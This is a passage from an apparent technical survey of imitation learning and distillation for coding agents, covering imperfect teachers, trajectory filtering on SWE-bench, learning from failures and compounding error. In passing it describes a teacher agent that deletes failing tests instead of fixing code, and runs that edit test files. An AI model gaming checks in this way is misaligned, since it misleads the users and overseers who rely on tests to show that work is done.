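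Small flaws in a teacher may cost little. Gawas and colleagues let the teacher stop calculating once it was within 10 per cent of the optimum, instead of 1 per cent. The student's cost rose from 1,670.8 to 1,715.8, while training time fell from 99 hours to 26. (In this comparison the teacher also labelled states that the student had reached.)

### Four kinds of imperfect teacher

Two teachers with the same score can produce very different students, depending on why they lose points.

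A teacher's random mistakes do the least damage to its student. A teacher might know which of five commands is right but pick one of the five at random 40 per cent of the time. It would then choose the right command with probability 0.68 and each of the others with probability 0.08. A student that learns these probabilities and always takes the most probable command would always be right. In a repair that needs six correct commands in a row, the teacher would succeed about 10 per cent of the time and the student every time. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result.

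Copying can amplify a teacher's consistent mistakes. If a teacher deletes a failing test in 60 per cent of cases instead of repairing the code, a student that always takes the most probable action will delete it every time. *HuluOPD* (2026) trained two medical models on the answers of five specialist models, with no correct answers to check against. When teacher and student were both wrong, the students chose the teacher's wrong option in 72 and 65 per cent of cases, up from 55 and 44 per cent before training. Purely random mistakes would have varied among the wrong options and left much less of a pattern to copy.

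A teacher may also be skilled in only some states. If it is right on 90 per cent of database bugs and 30 per cent of interface bugs, it scores 60 per cent on an even mixture of the two, but nobody should use its recordings for both.

Finally, the teacher may be good at a different task from the one the student needs to learn. For example, an agent told to make the smallest possible change will reliably patch symptoms. A student meant to remove causes will learn the wrong habit from it, and more recordings will only strengthen that habit.

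### When a student beats its teachers

Copying several teachers can cancel some of their errors. Take five teachers, each with a fixed habit in every state and a choice between two plausible actions. Each teacher's habit is right in 70 per cent of states, and they go wrong independently. The chance that at least three of the five are right in a given state is

10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

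A student trained on recordings from all five teachers can take this vote without anyone organising it. In a state where three teachers revert the patch and two keep editing, behaviour cloning trains the student to give those actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the student samples from these probabilities, it is right 70 per cent of the time across all states, the same as a single teacher. If it always takes the more probable action, it follows the majority and is right 84 per cent of the time.

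A language model's temperature setting controls how strongly it favors its most probable outputs. The model usually raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 unchanged, while a temperature of 0.1 turns them into about 0.98 and 0.02. Zhang and colleagues prove that a student at temperature 1 never beats its best teacher if all the teachers contribute equally in every state.

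Majority voting gains nothing if the teachers all make the same errors. If five versions of one model are each right 70 per cent of the time and fail on the same bugs, their majority is also right 70 per cent of the time. Voting can even reduce accuracy. If five independent teachers are each right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right 32 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues used chess to test for what they call transcendence, in which a model outperforms every source of its training data. They trained three models on move lists from Lichess games, using players rated up to 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average,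 and by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often lose by blundering at a critical moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. These players varied less in their choice of moves, so a vote had less to correct. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. They also say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond its experts.

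Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested averaging and two other routes with invented facts, which no model could have known beforehand. Simulated experts wrote short texts about these facts, and the texts included the experts' mistakes. With 100 experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts and erred independently, the trained model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly. It could learn a fact that most experts got wrong, because their wrong answers were spread over many alternatives while the right answers were all the same.

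Specialisation can help even when non-experts share misconceptions. Suppose teacher A is right on 90 per cent of database bugs and 30 per cent of interface bugs, and teacher B is the reverse. If both supply equal numbers of recordings for each kind of bug, a student at temperature 1 is right 60 per cent of the time. If each supplies 80 per cent of the recordings in its own speciality, the student is right 78 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), which is better than either teacher's average of 60 per cent. In the experiment by Abreu and colleagues, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. A trainer with several coding agents can arrange this by giving each agent the tasks it is good at.

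The third route is to combine knowledge from different teachers, as when one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that writer was born. This was much harder. The model answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing shortcuts. It answered more than 60 per cent correctly when it wrote down the intermediate fact first.

### Estimating how good the teachers are

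A trainer with recordings of mixed quality can also try to estimate which ones are good and give those more weight. Every method for doing this has to rely on something other than the assumption that the teacher is good.

In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) ask a judge to give confidence scores to a small share of the state-action pairs. Each score is the probability that the pair came from an optimal policy. Their method builds on GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning). Like Baram and Mannor's method, GAIL rewards the student through a classifier, but it compares actions as well as states.

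The first method, 2IWIL, trains another classifier to predict the missing scores. It then runs GAIL with each pair weighted by its score divided by the average score. If the average is one third, a pair with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.7 and a pair with a score of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.3. The second method, IC-GAIL, doesn't predict scores, because errors in them would carry over into the weights. It mixes the student's behaviour with the poor part of the demonstrations, in the same proportions as in the original data, and trains the student until the mixture resembles the full set of demonstrations. The mixture can match the full set only if the student's behaviour resembles the optimal part.

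Wu and colleagues tested both methods on five simulated bodies. A third of the demonstrations came from an optimal policy and the rest from two partly trained ones, and 20 per cent of the state-action pairs had scores. Both methods did far better than GAIL, which doesn't use scores, and both tolerated moderate noise in the scores. But the scores came from a classifier trained on demonstration data, so the experiment doesn't show that people could score single actions equally well. The methods need some optimal behaviour in the data and a scorer that can recognise it.

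**Learning policy and expertise together.** ILEED, from Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, requires no scores, but the trainer must know which teacher supplied each recording. The method describes every teacher as a blend of one shared optimal policy π* and random choice:

πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / (number of actions)

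A teacher's expertise ρᵢ(s) lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from state to state. Training looks for the policy and expertise values that together make the recordings most probable. Suppose there are five possible actions. In the same state, a teacher with expertise 0.9 reverts a patch and a teacher with expertise 0.1 keeps editing. If reverting is right, the model gives this pair of choices a probability of 0.92 × 0.18, or 0.166. If editing is right, the probability is 0.02 × 0.28, or 0.006. The recordings therefore favour reverting by about 30 to 1, whereas an ordinary vote would be tied.

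ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7 per cent on average. One test used a grid world with moving obstacles and ten teachers, of whom one was competent and the others acted almost at random. ILEED scored 0.91 and behaviour cloning scored 0.18. In another test, three teachers had each mastered a different one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. The student scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best teacher. When all three teachers were good at every task, the student scored 0.89 and the teachers 0.94, so estimating expertise slightly lowers performance when there is nothing to correct.

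The formula treats every error as random noise. If most teachers share a mistake, the method can identify that mistake as the optimal policy and rate the one teacher who avoids it as poor.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) presents IRLEED, a method that allows for teachers with different aims. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the teacher's behaviour, then trains the student to pursue it. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that with the plain form of this approach, the student only matches the average teacher. IRLEED models each teacher as pursuing a personal reward, which is a true reward shared by all the teachers plus an individual bias. It also assigns each teacher a precision, which measures how reliably they pursue their personal reward. The student then pursues the shared reward.

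In a simulated moon landing with teachers that were both biased and imprecise, the average teacher earned 46 per cent of the best teacher's return. Students trained without access to the simulator earned 84 per cent with ILEED and 134 per cent with IRLEED. The best of these teachers earned only 171, though, so the IRLEED student earned about 229, still less than the 277 of the best teacher in the clean data set. IRLEED also relies on teachers having different biases. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large personal biases so that the shared reward explains as much as possible, which means a bias common to all teachers would end up in the shared reward. They give no guarantee that the method recovers the true reward.

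If the recordings include returns, the trainer can give high-return actions more weight in the loss. Cao and Sadigh's quality score uses returns in a similar way. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) copied a neural network that controls an offshore wind farm into a simpler model that people can inspect. The teacher's average cost was €0.21 per megawatt of capacity in each 15-minute period. The student's was €0.63 with equal weights and €0.58 with weights based on return. Both students' actions differed from the teacher's by the same amount on average, so the weighted student did better because its errors occurred where they cost less.

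A high return can also reflect easy circumstances. In some periods any controller would have lost money, so Bruninx and colleagues based the weights on how much more the teacher earned than a simple rule would have. Weighting bug repairs by raw return would similarly favour easy bugs over good decisions. The method therefore needs a return for every action and a baseline. Keeping only the repairs that pass their tests is the crudest form of this weighting.

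### Teachers too strong to follow

A teacher with a higher score doesn't always produce a better student. Gawas and colleagues also trained a student on the planner that knew every future caller. This planner has no shortfall, but its student's cost was 2,137.4, compared with 1,678.5 for the imperfect teacher's student. Copying error alone came to 838.2. The planner could accept ordinary callers early because it knew how much room the urgent ones would need. Its student didn't know this and turned away 15 per cent of urgent callers, compared with 6 per cent for the other student. When the planner also labelled the states that its student reached, the cost fell to 1,957.0, still higher than for the imperfect teacher's student.

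Coding agents show a similar reversal. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) collected successful trajectories from four models on the same set of about 8,100 command-line tasks, using the same harness. They trained students with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters on each model's trajectories and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work.

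| Teacher | Teacher's score | Average turns per task | Actions preceded by a relevant check | 8B student's score | 32B student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 2.5% | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 7.3% | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 6.5% | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 13.4% | 10.5 | 20.6 |

Students trained by the strongest teacher performed worst, while those trained by the weakest teacher performed best. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how often a teacher checks before it acts, for example by reading a file before editing it. A very capable model can often skip the check and still be right, but a weaker student that copies the same short sequence of actions has to guess.

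Several tests support this explanation, though the effect is smaller than the table suggests. Leaving the checking turns out of the training targets lowered the 32B student's score from 20.6 to 13.8, but it also removed 40 per cent of the turns. In a fairer comparison that left out equal numbers of turns, the student scored 17.2 without the relevant checks and 19.1 without randomly chosen turns. Length did not explain the results, since students trained on DeepSeek's longest successful trajectories did worse than those trained on its shortest. More surprisingly, a 32B student trained on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed trajectories scored 16.1, slightly above one trained on Claude's 8,100 successful ones. The 8B student learned much less from the failures, scoring 3.5.

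The comparison used only tasks that all four teachers had solved. This makes it a fair test of style, but it removes a strong teacher's main advantage, which is that it can supply solutions to harder tasks.

Robots can also learn poorly from teachers that perform too smoothly. The teacher in *Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026) always gripped a peg exactly at the intended point, so its recordings never showed what to do with a peg held off-centre. The student gripped the peg a few millimetres off and pressed it against the edge of the slot. The developers then made the teacher vary its grip by up to 6 millimetres and demonstrate the corrections.

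### Students stronger than their teachers

A student gains more when its teacher is further ahead. Across 87 medical data sets, the larger student in *HuluOPD* gained about 0.7 points for every point of the teacher's lead, and the smaller one gained about 0.6. Where the teacher had no lead, the gain disappeared.

A student that is already competent can also get worse by imitating a teacher. *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) fine-tuned coding models on solutions by Claude, Codex and Grok. A 32B student solved 82.0 per cent of a set of Python problems before training and between 77.3 and 80.0 per cent afterwards, depending on the teacher. A 7B student fell from 76.7 per cent to between 69.3 and 74.0 per cent. The teachers were frontier models, but the students had little left to learn on problems of this kind.

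Sometimes the only available teacher is weaker than the student. A more capable model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than its teacher because it doesn't absorb every error. This is called weak-to-strong generalisation. Suppose a weak teacher mislabels bug reports depending on the time of day, which the student can't see and which is unrelated to the reports. The student finds no pattern in these errors and averages them out. If the teacher instead mislabels all long reports, the student learns the mistake because it can see how long each report is.

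Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for linear students, with error measured as the average squared distance from the truth. In their main case,

student's error = error with perfect labels + the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent

Suppose a student would have an error of 1 even with perfect labels. Teacher A has an error of 5, but the student can represent only 1 of that, so a student trained by A ends up with an error of 2. Teacher B has an error of 3, all of which the student can represent, so a student trained by B ends up with an error of 4, even though B is the more accurate teacher.

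Li and Cai also prove that no number of unlabelled examples is always enough to show which teacher is better for the student. They construct two situations in which the observable data are identical but the better teacher is different. A limited number of correct labels is enough to identify the better teacher. For a fixed noise level and target precision, the number needed depends on how many teachers are being compared, not on the size of the student. The theory does not cover ordinary fine-tuning of language models, which is non-linear.

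Language-model agents have surpassed single teachers too. In *Beyond the Teacher* (2026), two students practised household tasks in a text-based simulator while the teacher's probabilities corrected their choices. At their peak they solved 57.4 per cent of the tasks their teachers usually failed, and more than 93 per cent of those the teachers usually solved. In one episode, the student had to heat an apple. Training raised its probability of going to the microwave from less than 0.0001 to 0.87. The teacher gave the next step, heating the apple, a probability of only 0.076, and the student's own probability for it fell from 0.82 to 0.58, which was still enough. The student had learned the missing step before losing its ability to do the next one. Training keeps pulling the student towards the teacher, so when to stop matters. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) reports a much smaller lead,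 36.2 against 35.3 in mathematics, for a student whose teacher came from the same model.

### Checks before choosing a teacher

1. Run the teacher and the untrained student on the same tasks, in the student's harness, and compare them separately for each kind of task. Leave out the kinds where the teacher has no lead.
2. Have the teacher repeat some tasks ten times from the same state. Wrong actions that vary from run to run are slips, which a low temperature can remove. The same wrong action every time is a habit, and the student will learn it.
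3. With several teachers, count how often they fail together. Two independent teachers that each fail on 30 per cent of tasks should both fail on about 9 per cent. If they both fail on 25 per cent, a vote between such teachers will correct very little.
4. Read some successful trajectories and look for the evidence behind each action. If a teacher edits the right file without having searched for it, find out whether the student could have known which file to open.
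5. Ask what the teacher was trying to achieve, including any instructions in its prompt that the student will not receive.
6. Set aside some tasks with reliable answers that neither the teacher nor the student has helped to produce.
7. Train a trial student on a small, equal number of recordings from each candidate and compare the students on those tasks. When Yang and colleagues repeated their comparison with 1,700 trajectories per teacher instead of 8,100, DeepSeek again had the best students and Claude the worst.

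## Collecting and filtering demonstrations from coding agents

After choosing a teacher, a trainer needs recordings of it at work. For coding agents, these usually show the teacher working on old bugs from public software projects, because a project's history contains both the problem and a way to check the answer.

Developers call a problem report on the code-hosting site GitHub an issue. Whoever fixes it submits the change as a pull request, often with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. To turn this into a task, researchers restore the code to its state before the fix and give an agent the issue. The agent has to produce a patch, a line-by-line list of additions and deletions. SWE-bench, which *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) calls the standard benchmark for coding agents, collects such tasks from 12 popular Python projects. A patch resolves the issue if the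 tests that used to fail now pass and no test that used to pass now fails. Most studies report resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked for solvability and valid tests.

The agent works through a harness such as SWE-agent or OpenHands. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave their teacher four tools in OpenHands: one to read and edit files, one to run shell commands, one to reason at length between actions and one to submit the solution. The harness runs inside a sandbox, an isolated copy of the project together with the libraries it depends on. Sandboxes take a lot of work to build, and of the more than 180,000 tasks that Ludwig and colleagues gathered from public collections, only 13,500 came with a complete sandbox.

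The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Load the old version of the project into a sandbox and delete all later versions, so that the teacher can't look up the real fix.
2. Give the teacher the issue and let it work until it submits a patch or reaches a step limit, often 100. Repeat this several times if the budget allows.
3. Run the tests on each patch and keep only the trajectories that pass. This is outcome filtering.
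4. Train the student by behaviour cloning on every response in those trajectories, with the tool outputs as context only.

Suppose the teacher makes four attempts at an issue and only one passes, after 40 steps. The student gets the 40 state-action pairs from that attempt and nothing from the other three. All 40 pairs have equal weight, so a step that located the bug counts as much as one that reopened a file for the third time.

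### What passing the tests leaves out

*From Patches to Trajectories* measured what this procedure yields on SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 Python issues, of which 2,126 were in working order. Qwen3-Coder-480B produced no passing patch for 70.2 per cent of the issues, which leaves roughly 630 to learn from. GLM-5 produced none for 64.7 per cent, which leaves roughly 750.

The teacher fails mostly on the harder issues, where an example would help the student most. Extra attempts solve few of them. When Qwen3-Coder-480B tried every issue four times, the share it solved at least once rose from about 29 to 34.3 per cent.

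Trajectories that pass the tests have faults too. In 7.6 per cent of those from Qwen3-Coder-480B and 9.3 per cent of those from GLM-5, the teacher used all 100 steps without declaring itself finished. The harness cut it off when the code happened to pass, so a student can't learn from these trajectories when to stop. When the teachers opened a file, they reread lines they had already seen 6.8 and 8.6 per cent of the time, respectively. Some wrong patches also pass because the tests are weak, a problem the benchmarks share.

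### Using the developer's patch without giving away the answer

Each of these issues comes with a developer's patch, which outcome filtering doesn't use. Showing the patch to the teacher would be a mistake for the same reason as giving the teacher a note that names the file with the bug. *From Patches to Trajectories* therefore describes a way to use the patch to guide the teacher without revealing it.

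First, one language model works backwards from the patch, listing what a developer would have had to find out or produce before the patch made sense, along with the command that would reveal each item. A second model removes any item that nobody would have thought to look for without seeing the patch. The remaining items, a median of 18 per issue, form a graph that puts facts and milestones (such as a script that reproduces the bug) in an order that someone could follow without having seen the patch.

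One of the issues concerns moto, a Python library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. A function ignored the user's filter and listed the rules of every security group instead of just one. The developer fixed it by changing one line so that the function read its filters with the same helper as neighbouring functions. The first model proposed the item "the fix is to call the helper at line 197", and the second removed it because it gave away the patch. The second model kept the fact that a neighbouring function uses the helper, since anyone could discover this by reading the file.

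The method then builds the trajectory forwards. The teacher, which has access to neither the patch nor the graph, writes two possible continuations of ten steps each. A curating model may rewrite one step in a continuation to steer it towards an item that is now within reach, and the teacher continues from there. A step's score is the number of items it establishes divided by the number that were within reach, and a continuation's score is the sum of its steps' scores.

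Without intervention, the teacher looked for the moto bug in the wrong layer of the code, spent about 100 more steps there and broke an existing test. The curating model replaced an empty thought with a proposal to check how the neighbouring function reads its filters, which established one of four items within reach. The teacher then opened the helper without being prompted to (one of five) and searched for other functions that use it (one of four), for a score of 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.70. The unedited continuations scored 0.25 and 0.58. The method picks the shortest candidate that scores above a minimum of about 0.5, adds its first few steps to the trajectory and plans again from there. The finished trajectory must still pass the tests.

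Every rewritten step must pass two checks. A program confirms that the files and functions the step mentions have already appeared in the issue or in earlier output, and a language model judges whether the step's reasoning follows from what the teacher has seen. Removing these checks lowered the larger student's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 50.4 to 43.2 per cent. The graph is close to a full solution. Qwen3-Coder-480B solved 29 per cent of the training issues from the issue text alone and 94 per cent when it could also read the graph.

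### Where the improvement comes from

These are the results on SWE-bench Verified for a student with 32 billion parameters and Qwen3-Coder-480B as its teacher:

| Training data | Resolve rate | Cost of running the student, per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Passing runs, one attempt per issue | 39.6% | $0.92 |
| Passing runs, four attempts per issue, shortest kept | 43.2% | $0.86 |
| Curated trajectories, same number as in the first row | 42.4% | $0.85 |
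| All curated trajectories | 50.4% | $0.78 |

The full method gained 10.8 points over ordinary outcome filtering and made the student about 15 per cent cheaper to run, because it took fewer steps. With other student-teacher pairs, the gain on this benchmark was between 7.2 and 10.6 points.

With equal numbers of trajectories, the gain shrinks to 2.8 points here and to between 0.8 and 1.8 points in the other combinations. Each of these differences is weak evidence on its own, because each student attempted each issue only once, and Shen and colleagues found that coding agents' scores typically vary by 1.2 points (the median standard deviation) between repetitions of the same experiment. But the curated data did better in all eight comparisons, which covered two students, two teachers and two benchmarks, so it probably does give a small advantage.

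*From Patches to Trajectories* attributes the remaining 8.0 points to hard issues that outcome filtering discards. The teacher could not have solved most of these issues by itself, but the equal-sized set was drawn at random from the curated trajectories, so it should have contained the same proportion of hard issues as the full set. The main difference was that the full set was nearly three times as large. The developer's patch therefore seems to help mostly by making almost every issue usable, and less by improving the individual steps. Running the teacher four times and keeping the shortest passing run did about as well as the equal-sized curated set, though it took a fifth more computing than the whole curation.

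### Training without checking the result

If the number of usable issues matters so much, the requirement to pass the tests may do more harm than good. Shen and colleagues replaced it with a check that runs no tests. They point the teacher at a random function and tell it, vaguely, that a certain kind of bug is nearby. The teacher makes some change and writes a pull-request description for it. Then it starts afresh with only that description and tries to make the same change again. The check compares the two patches:

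r = (lines of the original patch that also appear in the new patch) / (lines of the original patch)

If the original patch changes ten lines and the new one contains six of them, r is 0.6. This comparison doesn't require tests, so a company could use it on private code that has none.

Shen and colleagues trained students on trajectories with different minimum values of r, from 1 down to no minimum. With up to 7,400 trajectories, the students' resolve rates stayed within 2.9 points of each other. There could still be a real difference between settings, since each had only three runs and the p-value for a difference was 0.066, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. But any such difference is unlikely to favour strict checking, because Shen and colleagues judged the unchecked trajectories to be at least as good as the checked ones. They suggest that even a wrong trajectory can teach a student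 how to interpret an instruction, find its way around a project and turn an intention into an edit. They add that checking may become necessary once a student has mastered these skills.

Their best student trained on about 25,000 unchecked trajectories and resolved 49.5 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 24.4 per cent before training.

Other properties of the recordings mattered more than whether the patch was correct. When Shen and colleagues deleted the teacher's reasoning from 4,200 trajectories and left only the tool calls, the student's resolve rate fell from 41 to 23 per cent, roughly where it had been before training. Long trajectories also need care, because many are longer than the student can read at once. Students trained on trajectories that lost only a small part at the end reached 43.0 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for students trained on a random selection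 of shortened trajectories.

Ludwig and colleagues went further and forbade the teacher to run the project's code. It could only read files, reason and edit, so it did not need a complete sandbox. They discarded the 35 per cent of attempts in which the teacher tried to run code, applied some further filters and kept 300,000 trajectories from 150,000 pull requests. The student trained on these first, then on another 13,000 trajectories in which the teacher could run code and tests. The 32-billion-parameter student resolved 62.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 55.7 per cent for a student that skipped the first stage. On a benchmark in other programming languages, the figures were 44.1 and 30.8 per cent, even though all the training tasks were in Python.

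Ludwig and colleagues did not require the 13,000 trajectories to pass the tests either. They filtered by the teacher's behavior, removing runs that hit the step limit, changed no code, edited the files used for testing or made repeated tool errors. This removes runs that hit the step limit even if their code happens to pass, and keeps orderly attempts that end in a wrong patch. They did not train a student on only the passing runs for comparison.

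Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *OPEN-SWE-TRACES*. They recorded two teachers in two harnesses, collecting 207,489 trajectories in nine programming languages, again filtered by conduct. In 65,244 of them, or 31 per cent, the final patch passes the tests. The paper gives the rate as 40.6 per cent, which does not match its counts. One teacher wrote out its reasoning and the other did not, and the student learned to work both with and without written reasoning.

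| Benchmark | Student's mode | Trained on passing runs only | Trained on all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | With reasoning | 55.3% | 58.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Without reasoning | 57.7% | 59.8% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | With reasoning | 40.5% | 47.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Without reasoning | 49.6% | 57.1% |

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that excluding failed runs is counterproductive. Their full collection was about three times as large as the set of passing runs, though, so a failed run may still be less useful than a passing one. A trainer who already has the recordings still has reason to keep the failures, because discarding them lowered every score.

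The choice of harness also affects what the student learns. Ahmad and colleagues trained students in one of two harnesses, and the students lost 0.7 to 4.6 points when they worked in the other. Shen and colleagues trained their student in SWE-agent, and in a different harness it could get stuck rechecking edits it had already made. The researchers had to write a program that translates tool names, file paths and even the spacing of the outputs.

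### Different kinds of quality

*From Patches to Trajectories* argues that a trajectory is only as useful to the student as its weakest step. Shen and colleagues argue that its value comes from the skills it demonstrates, even if the patch is wrong. These views differ, but most of the experiments behind them do not conflict, because they vary different properties of the data.

One way to filter demonstrations is by whether the final patch is correct. *From Patches to Trajectories* required a passing patch throughout, so its gains can't show that this requirement helps. Shen and colleagues compared equal-sized samples with and without the requirement and found no clear benefit. Ahmad and colleagues found that dropping it helped when doing so added more data. None of these studies shows that a student learns more from correct patches than from the same number of incorrect ones.

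The effect of flawed individual steps seems to depend on the kind of flaw. *From Patches to Trajectories* also tested SWE-Lego, a method that leaves out of the loss any step that led to a tool error. This raised resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified by only 0.2 to 1.0 points, whereas including rewritten steps that relied on things the teacher had not yet seen lowered them by 7.2 points. This is probably because the recording shows both an ordinary error and the teacher's response to it. When a step relies on hidden knowledge, the recording doesn't show the reason for it, so the student can only learn to guess. This explanation also fits the earlier finding that students do worse when they copy strong teachers that act without checking first.

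The amount and variety of data made the most consistent difference. Nearly tripling the number of curated trajectories added 8.0 points, the 300,000 trajectories without execution added 6.5, and the failed runs added between 2.1 and 7.5. In all three cases the student trained on more recordings and a wider range of situations, so the studies don't show which mattered.

The students in these experiments started well below their teachers and still had basic skills to learn, which may be why wrong patches did so little harm. A student that can already navigate a large project would gain less from training on another failed attempt. For a weaker student, it seems reasonable to filter by conduct first, keep the reasoning and cover as many projects as possible. Where tests exist, the trainer can use them to choose between several attempts at the same issue, and keep a well-conducted failure if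 none passes.

### Learning from failed runs

Plain behaviour cloning trains the student on every action in a failed run, including mistakes such as the bad swap in the library-update example. If the trainer deletes the swap from the record, the later step that reverts it no longer makes sense. The trainer can instead keep the swap as context but leave it out of the loss, so that the student learns to recover from the mistake without learning to make it.

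To do this, the trainer has to know which step was the mistake. Tool errors are easy to find automatically, but the swap ran without error. *FailForge* (2026) notes that individual bad steps are hard to identify in repository tasks, because feedback comes only at the end and a decision can have effects much later.

Successful runs can also hide mistakes. *GeoDisaster* (2026), on agents that analyse geographical data about disasters, warns that a run may succeed because later actions made up for earlier violations of the agent's rules. A student that imitates such a run learns to tolerate violations. The developers therefore look for common types of failure, replace each wrong action with one that is valid in the same situation, and train on the situations paired with their corrected actions. The developers of the language model *Motif 3* (2026) use unsuccessful runs in a similar way. A preliminary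 model finds the decisions where agents tend to go wrong, and the developers create related cases with corrected actions and add them to the complete trajectories.

Another option is to show the agent an entire failed attempt and let it try again, which avoids having to find the bad step. *FC-SWE* (2026) tests this with reinforcement learning. During training, the agent sees the failed patch, the test feedback and the earlier history before its second attempt at an issue. The trained agent resolved 41.7 per cent of issues at the first attempt and 19.0 per cent of the rest at the second, or 52.8 per cent in total. When the agent saw only the original issue before its second attempt in training, it resolved 12.6 per cent of the remaining issues at the second attempt and 47.9 per cent in total. Training on the failed attempts therefore taught the agent more than a second try alone. The researchers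 also tried rewarding the failed attempt whenever the second one succeeded, but the agent's success rate dropped midway through training before recovering.

Larger students may learn more from failures, as they did in Yang and colleagues' comparison of four teachers. Recordings of a teacher show recoveries only from the teacher's own mistakes. The student will make different mistakes, so some methods have the teacher label the states the student reaches.

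### Permission to copy

The main students in these four studies learned from models with public weights, such as GLM, Qwen and MiniMax. With a closed model, the trainer also needs the provider's permission. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but says that the three Chinese labs it accused in February 2026 broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. In June 2026 it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). If a coding run takes 50 exchanges, 29 million would be enough for about 580,000 runs, nearly twice the number in the largest collection described above. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic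 later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, a period that overlaps with the one covered by the June figure.

Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June accusation for the Chinese newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not yet responded to a request for comment. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common compression technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress. Both sides thus accept the technique itself but disagree about how the companies obtained access and whether Anthropic's account is accurate. Anthropic has now attributed such campaigns to seven Chinese labs, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that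 neither Anthropic's figures nor the US agencies' advisory measures how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation.

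## Training on recordings or asking the teacher about the student's own states

Even carefully filtered recordings cover only states that the teacher reached. The trainer can instead let the student act and ask the teacher what it would have done in the states the student reached. This requires a teacher that stays available throughout training, so the choice between the two methods depends partly on how much a student loses by learning from recordings alone.

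### How small errors accumulate

Suppose an attempt earns one point for every correct step, and the student errs in 1 per cent of the states it knows from the recordings. If it always got back on track at the next step, it would lose half a point over 50 steps and one point over 100. Now suppose that it can never recover, so that it earns nothing from its first mistake onwards. The chance of getting through t steps without a mistake is 0.99ᵗ, so the expected loss over H steps is

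(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99ᴴ)

The student loses about 11 points out of 50 at the shorter horizon and about 37 out of 100 at the longer one. Doubling the horizon more than triples the loss, although the student is just as accurate at each step.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell turned this reasoning into a general bound in 2010. If ε is the student's error rate in the teacher's states, the chance of any mistake in H steps is at most εH, and a mistake costs at most the whole return, R:

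J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ ε · H · R

When every step can earn a point, R equals H and the bound becomes εH², which is why people call it quadratic. In the example, it allows a loss of up to 25 points over 50 steps and all 100 points over 100 steps. If bug repair earns a single reward of 1 at the end, R is 1 and the bound grows only linearly with H.

Coding agents drift away from their teachers. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, converted the trajectories of student and teacher agents into numerical vectors and found that the mismatch grew as each attempt went on. The drift can occur in the project's files and in the agent's own earlier text, which it rereads at every turn.

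### When recordings are enough

The quadratic bound was long the main theoretical argument for interactive training. Foster and colleagues showed that it depends on the choice of loss. The older analysis counted mismatched actions, whereas they studied the log loss, which is the behaviour-cloning loss that builders of language models already use. For a teacher that always takes the same action in the same state, they prove that, with probability 1 − δ,

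J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

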